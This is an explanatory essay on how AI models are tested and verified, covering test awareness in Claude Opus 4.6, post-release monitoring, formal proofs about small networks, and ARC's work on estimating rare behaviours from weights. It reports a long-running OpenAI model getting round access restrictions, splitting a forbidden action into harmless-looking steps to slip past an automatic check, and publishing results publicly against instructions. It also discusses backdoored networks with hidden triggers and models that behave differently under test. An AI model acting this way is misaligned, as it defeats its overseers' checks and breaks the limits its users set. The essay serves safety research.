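Anthropic suppressed the patterns in Claude Opus 4.6's intermediate results that go with recognizing a test, to see whether the model's behaviour would change. *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, quotes the finding that some kinds of bad behaviour became modestly more common, particularly going along with harmful instructions and helping with misuse, while results on most other tests changed little.

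Anthropic wrote that this result suggests, to some extent, that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests indicate. Mowshowitz agrees with the company that the effect on test results is small so far, but he expects models to recognize tests more and more without mentioning it in their written reasoning, where testers could see it. Another possible explanation for the result is that the intervention changed more than Anthropic intended. A crude request for help with a crime looks like a test partly because it looks suspicious, so making a model less able to recognize tests might also make it less wary of suspicious requests.

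The lookup table suggests a way to avoid the problem. The output probabilities of a model with fixed weights and no memory depend only on its input, so they can differ between a test and real use only if the text differs. If testers enter exactly what a user would have entered, they get the same probabilities that the model's reply to the user would have been drawn from. Replaying conversations comes close to this for ordinary chat. It is harder for agents, because testers usually have to fake the files and web pages that an agent opens. OpenAI used a second language model to simulate the tools for a coding agent. At first, another program that compared a real and a simulated session could nearly always identify the simulated one. After OpenAI gave the second model access to the original files and to records of past tool responses, the program did little better than chance.

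### Testing after release

Some failures appear only when a model is in use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. When some OpenAI staff used it under supervision, the model did things that the company's tests had not revealed. It often kept trying until it found a way round restrictions on what it could access, whereas earlier models had usually stopped. It once got past an automatic check by splitting a forbidden action into steps that each looked acceptable.

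OpenAI's tests dated from when models worked on shorter tasks. Using them for this model meant assuming that a model that behaves well for a few steps will behave well for hundreds. This regularity hypothesis was false. For example, the company found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model further. It also added a monitor that looks at the whole course of a task and can interrupt it. Then it gave staff limited access again. The company concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so developers should release a model in stages, watch what it does and be ready to withdraw it.

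Monitoring handles part of the problem well, because it checks the inputs people actually send. Nobody has to guess them in advance, and the number of checks grows with use. A failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations will show up on the first day of a fairly small release. But one that happens once in ten million has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the first million conversations, and the company may take its absence as a reason to release the model to everyone.

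Monitoring also depends on a person or program recognizing a failure. Users in the GPT-4o trial rated the sycophantic replies highly. OpenAI tested its new monitor on a small set of tasks in which the long-running model had already misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. This result is encouraging, but it covers only kinds of failure that OpenAI already knew about. Some of OpenAI's monitoring relies on reading a model's written reasoning, and the company warns that this will work less well if future models leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions.

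A company can withdraw a model from its own servers within about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but it can't recall weights that other people have downloaded. It also can't always reverse what a model has done. The long-running model once published its results on a public website, although its users had told it to share them only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and were using it in their own work.

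## Covering every input without listing it

A model's weights are a complete rule for producing its outputs, so people who have them don't have to rely on trying inputs. The weights are also far shorter than a table of every input and its output. Doubling GPT-2's window to 2,048 tokens would square the number of rows in its table but add only about 1.6 million weights to the 1.5 billion in the largest version.

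Olah's hope of reading a network like a program depends on this difference in length, but he thought the work would be at least as difficult as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program. A line of code such as "y = x + 5" means nothing to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Programmers have to work that out for each part of a program's memory, and researchers have to do the same for a network's intermediate results. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes this harder. Olah also warned against expecting the work to produce a short explanation.

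Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, were more doubtful. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and students understand those lines. But even when they can inspect every weight and intermediate result in the trained network, they can't say how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording think that understanding requires a compact description, and that many tasks don't have one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found rules like that for Go. Recognizing objects depends on a vast number of unrelated facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and no theory makes that list much shorter.

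They left open whether someone will find a way to describe trained networks compactly, or prove that nobody can. But their argument is about understanding how a whole network works, and proving one fact about every input sometimes takes much less understanding. Suppose the last step of a network subtracts so much from the score of one answer that nothing earlier in the network could make up for it. Then the network never gives that answer, whatever the input.

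### Checking whole regions at once

Engineers have replaced a real lookup table with neural networks and then proved facts about the networks. An early version of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, kept its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for an onboard computer. To save space, researchers trained 45 small networks to give the same advice in less than three megabytes total. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or no action ("clear of conflict").

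In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) studied networks that take five numbers as input. If the numbers are single-precision, each network has up to 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁸. The researchers proved facts about whole regions of these inputs without trying them one at a time.

The networks use a common type of neuron called a *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a tiny network of this type, with inputs x and y that can be any numbers from 0 to 1:

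output = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x).

If the inputs are only ever 0 or 1, this network computes XOR by cases, with one neuron detecting "only left" and the other "only right". Suppose we want the largest output for any x and y in the region. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the output can't be more than 2. This one line of arithmetic covers infinitely many inputs, but the bound is too high because the two neurons are never both positive. Splitting the region into two cases gives a tighter bound. If x is at least y, the output is x − y, and otherwise it is y − x. Neither can be more than 1, so the largest output is exactly 1.

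Splitting always works in principle. Once we know which neurons are positive, a ReLU network only adds and multiplies by constants, and a computer can find the largest output exactly. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, so there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 10⁹⁰. The method of Katz and colleagues splits on a neuron only when it can't make progress otherwise, which often avoids most of the cases.

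They proved, for example, that the networks they checked never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed. They also found an input for which a network broke another rule, about when it may change its earlier advice to turn weakly left. Their program ran out of time on a third rule.

Some delays of this sort are probably unavoidable. Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. This means that a rule-breaking input is easy to confirm once someone has it, but that a method for always finding one efficiently would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The reason is that ReLU networks can imitate logic. For inputs of 0 and 1:

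- "not x" is 1 − x.
- "x or y or z" is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z).
- "all m of these are true" is ReLU(their sum − (m − 1)).

With these pieces, we can turn any logical formula into a network that returns 1 exactly when the formula is true. Deciding whether a formula can be true is the best-known NP-complete problem, and a fast way to tell whether any given network ever returns 1 would also solve that problem quickly.

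NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and ordinary cases have become much easier. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which began in 2020, has included problems about whether a tiny change to a particular photograph can change the label it gets from VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. A proof about one photograph and its near copies does not cover other photographs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports that most earlier work on verifying networks proved local facts of this kind.

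Someone also has to write down the property to be verified. "Straight ahead and approaching" can be written as a range of numbers, but nobody knows how to do that for "instructions for making a nerve agent", so the oracle problem remains even with a perfect verifier.

### A proof about 16.8 million inputs

Gross and colleagues tried to get guarantees about a network's whole input space through *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out a network's mechanism from its weights. They trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. They chose four numbers because that gives 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists, few enough to try every one and compare each guarantee with what the network actually did. On average, the networks got 99.92% of lists right.

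Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program reads a network's weights and calculates a minimum accuracy. The argument shows that, for any network of this design, the true accuracy is never below the minimum calculated for it. Most of the proof is the record of running the program, so the researchers measured the proof's length by counting arithmetic operations.

A program that always returned 0 would give a valid but useless lower bound on a network's accuracy. Trying every list would give the exact accuracy but take about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. The researchers looked for programs that could guarantee a useful bound with fewer operations, and to do that they had to find out how the networks worked.

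The networks have one layer with only an attention mechanism. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. In the list 20, 60, 30, 41, nearly all the attention goes to 60, and the network copies whatever it attends to into its answer. Lists like 59, 59, 60, 59 are hard because the 60 gets only about 53% of the attention. The order of the numbers and a direct connection from the last number to the answer also have small effects.

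#### Letting a few lists stand for many

Gross and colleagues call a list *pure* if it contains at most three different numbers, which are the largest, the last and one other. They proved that if a network is right on all the pure lists related to a given list, it is right on that list too.

To see why, take the list 20, 60, 30, 41 and the wrong answer 41. Each number in the list pushes the network towards that answer or away from it. Because there is only one layer, and the last number stays the same, each number's push doesn't depend on the other two, once we multiply out the shares of attention. The network prefers 60 to 41 if the pushes add up to less than zero. Here are the totals with invented pushes, leaving out the effect of order:

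| List | Pushes towards 41 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20, 60, 20, 41 (pure) | 1 − 10 + 1 + 3 | −5 |
| 30, 60, 30, 41 (pure) | 2 − 10 + 2 + 3 | −3 |
| 20, 60, 30, 41 | 1 − 10 + 2 + 3 | −4 |

The total for the mixed list is always halfway between the totals for the two pure lists, so if both of those are negative, the mixed total is negative too. The same is true for every other wrong answer. The program handles order by assuming the worst possible order.

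There are about 89,000 ways to choose the three numbers, and the program checks these instead of 16.8 million lists. It counts a list as right only if every related pure list passes, even in its worst order. This proof is called *cubic* because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, or 34 million, which is 4 million times fewer than trying every list. It guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.31%, averaged over the 151 networks. Their actual accuracy is higher, because the program doesn't count some lists that the networks get right.

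Gross and colleagues shortened the proof further by taking the numbers two at a time, instead of going through every combination of three, and assuming the worst about whatever they left out. This can combine worst cases that never happen together. Suppose one part of a score is 0 when the largest number is even and 10 when it is odd, while another part is 10 when it is even and 0 when it is odd. The sum is always 10, but adding the lowest value of each part gives 0. They reduced this problem by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before looking for the lowest values. That raised the guarantee of their *sub-cubic* proof from 34.9% to 70.2%.

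| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Try every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The last column counts the unexplained values, meaning the separate values someone would still have to read off from the network even if all the proof's assumptions about the network's structure were true. Trying every list uses no such assumptions, so it leaves all 64 scores for each of the 2²⁴ lists unexplained, a total of 2³⁰ values. Across 102 kinds of proof, the shorter ones tended to leave fewer values unexplained.

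Proof length could give us a measure of understanding that doesn't rely on anyone's sense of having understood. If knowing how a network works lets us prove the same guarantee in fewer steps, we have understood something about it. Length has to be judged together with the guarantee, because the shortest proof guarantees nothing. Gross and colleagues found that a more faithful explanation gave a better guarantee at the same length. They simplified the attention scores by treating them as dependent only on a number's size, and the guarantees were higher for networks in which this was closer to true. But they acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. They had mostly worked out the mechanism beforehand by ordinary methods, and used the proofs to measure how much of the network it accounted for.

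#### Why small errors grow

The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying several grids of weights together. Gross and colleagues could simplify the final product with only a small error. When they simplified each grid separately to save more work, the errors were again small. But they didn't know how those errors combined, so they had to allow for the worst combination in the proof. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

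If we add up 100 errors that are each +1 or −1, and their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is usually within 20 of zero. But if we can't rule out that all the signs are the same, a proof has to allow for a total of 100. In a deep network, each layer can also magnify the errors from the layer before.

Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network don't build up. If they are right, that is a serious obstacle to proofs about large models, which have many more layers and far more unexplained weights. They suggest researchers might have to accept estimates that hold in typical cases instead of guarantees.

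Others have extended the proofs to networks that also have ordinary neurons. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so 14,400 pairs. Other researchers had published competing explanations of such networks. Wu and colleagues turned a new explanation into a proof that took about a third as long as trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. A proof can therefore help researchers choose between plausible explanations.

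In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) studied networks that do modular addition by the Pizza method. They found that the neurons together approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle. They used this to bound what the neurons do without checking every pair of numbers. These networks are still very small, and we could write correct programs for their tasks by hand.

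### A network that almost always returns 0

A guarantee of average accuracy isn't much use if only one row of the table matters. The trading firm Jane Street published a network as a puzzle, with all its weights and an example input, "vegetable dog". The network outputs 0 for that text and for almost every other. Someone who concluded from a million trials that it always outputs 0 would be right about nearly every row, but would miss the exceptions, which are the point of the puzzle.

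A university student named Alex began with the last two layers. All the weights were whole numbers, so someone had designed the network by hand. The final layers compared 16 values with 16 fixed ones. For a value v and its target x, they calculated

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 × ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1),

which is 1 if v equals x and 0 for every other whole number. The last neuron added up the 16 results and subtracted 15, so the network returned 1 only if all 16 values matched. Each value was a byte, with 256 possibilities, so if the values behaved like random numbers, a text would match with a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁸, which is hopeless for random trials.

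Alex then tried to work backwards from the target values to a text. He described the network as a set of equations and gave them to a solver, which ran without finishing. He merged neurons that only passed a value along, which cut the problem from about 2 million items to 75,000. He also calculated each neuron's largest possible value, layer by layer, much as in the two-neuron example above. Further simplification left about 20,000 yes-or-no variables, and the solver could get no further.

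Alex made progress by reasoning that the puzzle's designer must have used a function that is hard to reverse. One such kind is a *hash function*, which scrambles a text into a number of fixed length that is easy to compute but hard to turn back into the text. The pattern of layer widths repeated 32 times, which suggested a hash function that works in blocks. He ran some texts through the network and compared the values just before the final check with the outputs of several common hash functions. The values matched the outputs of one called MD5.

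Alex knew the condition for an output of 1, but he had no input that met it. The designer had relied on nobody being able to reverse MD5. Hints in the puzzle suggested that the answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space, which made the search small enough for a computer to finish. Alex had already tried pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words, but the answer turned out to be in a longer list.

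By reading the weights, Alex learned that the network would return 1 for some particular 16-byte hash, which he could never have learned by trying random texts. This didn't prove that the network always computes MD5, and in fact it gave wrong results for texts longer than 32 characters. Alex spent two days tracing the fault to the first seven layers, where the network stores the length of the text incorrectly. Jane Street hadn't known about it. Anyone who had compared the network with MD5 only on short texts would have been relying on a false regularity hypothesis.

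A hand-built puzzle isn't typical of trained networks, and training seems unlikely to produce a hash function by accident. But a dishonest developer could add one on purpose, and then even a verifier with all the weights might be unable to tell whether any input triggers the hidden behaviour.

### Estimating from weights instead of samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has been trying to estimate from a network's weights how often it does something, rather than whether it ever does. AIcrowd, which runs a contest with ARC, explains the motive on the contest's page: a sufficiently capable AI system is unlikely to fall for a staged temptation, so running it on many inputs won't reliably show whether it would undermine human control in an unusual situation. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) used the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects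 that the year is 2032.

Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update* (2025) describes a simple case in which knowing a model's structure helps. Suppose the model's output is catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. Then a catastrophe happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs. A tester who only watched for catastrophes would need about that many samples to see one, but a tester who knew about the three conditions could estimate how often each one holds from a few million samples and multiply the results.

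#### Networks with random weights

ARC's most complete results are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), which are plain stacks of neuron layers without attention. They gave the networks random weights and estimated each output's average over random inputs. The usual way to estimate this average is to run many inputs and take the mean.

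Their method calculates how values are distributed in each layer without running the network. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron receives values that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The neuron turns the negative values into zeros, and we can use calculus to find that its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 sampled values would typically be off by about 0.006. In a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its input is close to a bell curve and we can repeat the calculation layer by layer.

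This is only an approximation, because neurons in a layer share inputs and don't vary independently. The method therefore also tracks how pairs of neurons vary together, and its more accurate versions, which take more computing, do the same for groups of three or four. These quantities, called *cumulants*, measure how far the values depart from independent bell curves. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method needs less computing than sampling by a factor proportional to the number of neurons in a layer. The proof covers neurons that compute polynomials, and the researchers tested ReLU networks by experiment.

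In networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of the new methods had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller, and with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the new methods often take longer in practice because nobody has yet made the software efficient.

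The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value would exceed a high threshold, and compared their method with drawing 5,695 samples, which took about as much arithmetic. If none of those samples exceeded the threshold, we could conclude from the rule of three only that the probability is probably below 1 in 1,900. Their method's estimates were typically within 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000. The method did better than every alternative they tried until the probability fell to around 1 in 50 million.

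These estimates are accurate on average over random networks, but not guaranteed to be accurate for any particular one. The method also needs an exact mathematical description of the inputs, such as a bell curve, which doesn't exist for the messages people send to a chatbot.

In 2026, Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited others to improve on ARC's methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. The blogger jamesrahenry, who came 133rd of 311 on the public ranking of the first main round, reports that the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons and that purely analytic methods lost. One team replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with the exact value and calculated that this version would still have placed only about fifth. Most of the best published methods ran the network on carefully spread inputs. In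 jamesrahenry's own experiments, the depth at which sampling overtook the formulas rose from about 24 layers at a width of 64 to more than 48 at a width of 1,024. The contest networks were almost exactly at the crossover depth for their width. This is one competitor's account from before the final results, but it fits ARC's finding that depth is the weak point.

#### Networks that have learned something

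Training makes estimation harder, because it can create precise relationships between neurons that a method designed for random weights ignores. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) presents a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the adjustable numbers that include the weights. One family has to find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
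| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

With two numbers, the second-largest is just the smaller one. To find it, the 10-parameter network multiplies each number by a constant and compares the results. The constants change from one region of the input space to another. In two regions, the constants for the two numbers should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2,000, so the network is wrong when the numbers are almost the same. From this, the researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to what they measured. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to estimate the rate as accurately.

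For the 432-parameter network, the researchers worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other 11 have many connections of similar strength, and the researchers couldn't turn what they knew into a good estimate of the accuracy. They would consider it a major breakthrough to produce an estimate as good as sampling gives. In the August 2026 abstract of a talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described that target as surprisingly difficult for models of this size.

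There are partial results for larger networks. Hilton reported in a 2025 talk that, on language models with one to four layers, methods that used the weights estimated the probability of rare outputs more accurately than plain sampling did. The best of these methods still ran the models on inputs chosen to make the rare output more likely.

Wu and colleagues expect that an estimator will need information about how training produced a network's weights or, if an adversary built the network, how the adversary chose them. In the Jane Street puzzle, for example, an estimator that treated MD5's results as random would put the probability of an output of 1 at 1 in 2¹²⁸. But the designer picked the target by hashing two English words. If we draw pairs at random from a list of 100,000 words that includes both, the true probability is 1 in 10 billion. The estimate would be far too low, and inspecting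 the weights would not reveal the mistake.

### Is interpretability complete enough?

Some researchers doubt that anyone will understand a large model well enough to make claims about what it does on every input. Neel Nanda, who led the work on addition modulo 113, argued in a 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that current methods leave too much of a model unexplained to establish that something is absent. Researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed the part of the model that produces it.

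Dijkstra's remark about testing also applies to partly understanding a network. Someone who understands 90% of a network may find a dangerous mechanism in that part, but can't rule out one in the other 10%. Since nobody fully understands a network with 432 parameters, the sceptics have a strong case about models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

One answer is that a claim about all inputs doesn't always need a complete explanation. In the proofs of Gross and colleagues, the program assumes the worst about whatever the researchers failed to understand. The cubic proof's 95.31% is therefore a guaranteed minimum, even though the explanation behind it has gaps. This avoids the problem of overlooked parts, but the guarantee can weaken quickly. Better explanations were supposed to make short proofs possible, yet even on a one-layer network the shortest proofs lost about 30 percentage points.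 In a network with many layers, the errors would compound, and the same approach would probably guarantee nothing.

ARC's answer is to do without human understanding. Neyman expects that trained networks contain structures too complex for people to follow. He imagines an explanation in a formal language, possibly as long and unreadable as the network itself, which an algorithm would use to estimate what the network does. Training could build up this explanation step by step alongside the weights. ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation, an algorithm can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computing. This would avoid Lillicrap and Kording's objection, since an algorithm doesn't need a compact description. The conjecture is bold. Wu and colleagues note that it implies we could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.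 The center's executive director calls the research agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

Nanda takes the more modest view that interpretability is worth having as one safeguard among several. Black-box tests can't rule out hidden behaviour either, and the two approaches tend to miss different things. Land and Bartolo combined them in their search for faulty tokens, using the model's weights to choose which tokens to test.

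This seems the best-supported position for now. Knowing the weights already helps testers choose inputs, and for some small networks it has replaced testing. No one has yet used it to guarantee how a large language model behaves on every input. ARC's open challenge is to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and the largest version of GPT-2 has about 3.5 million times as many parameters.
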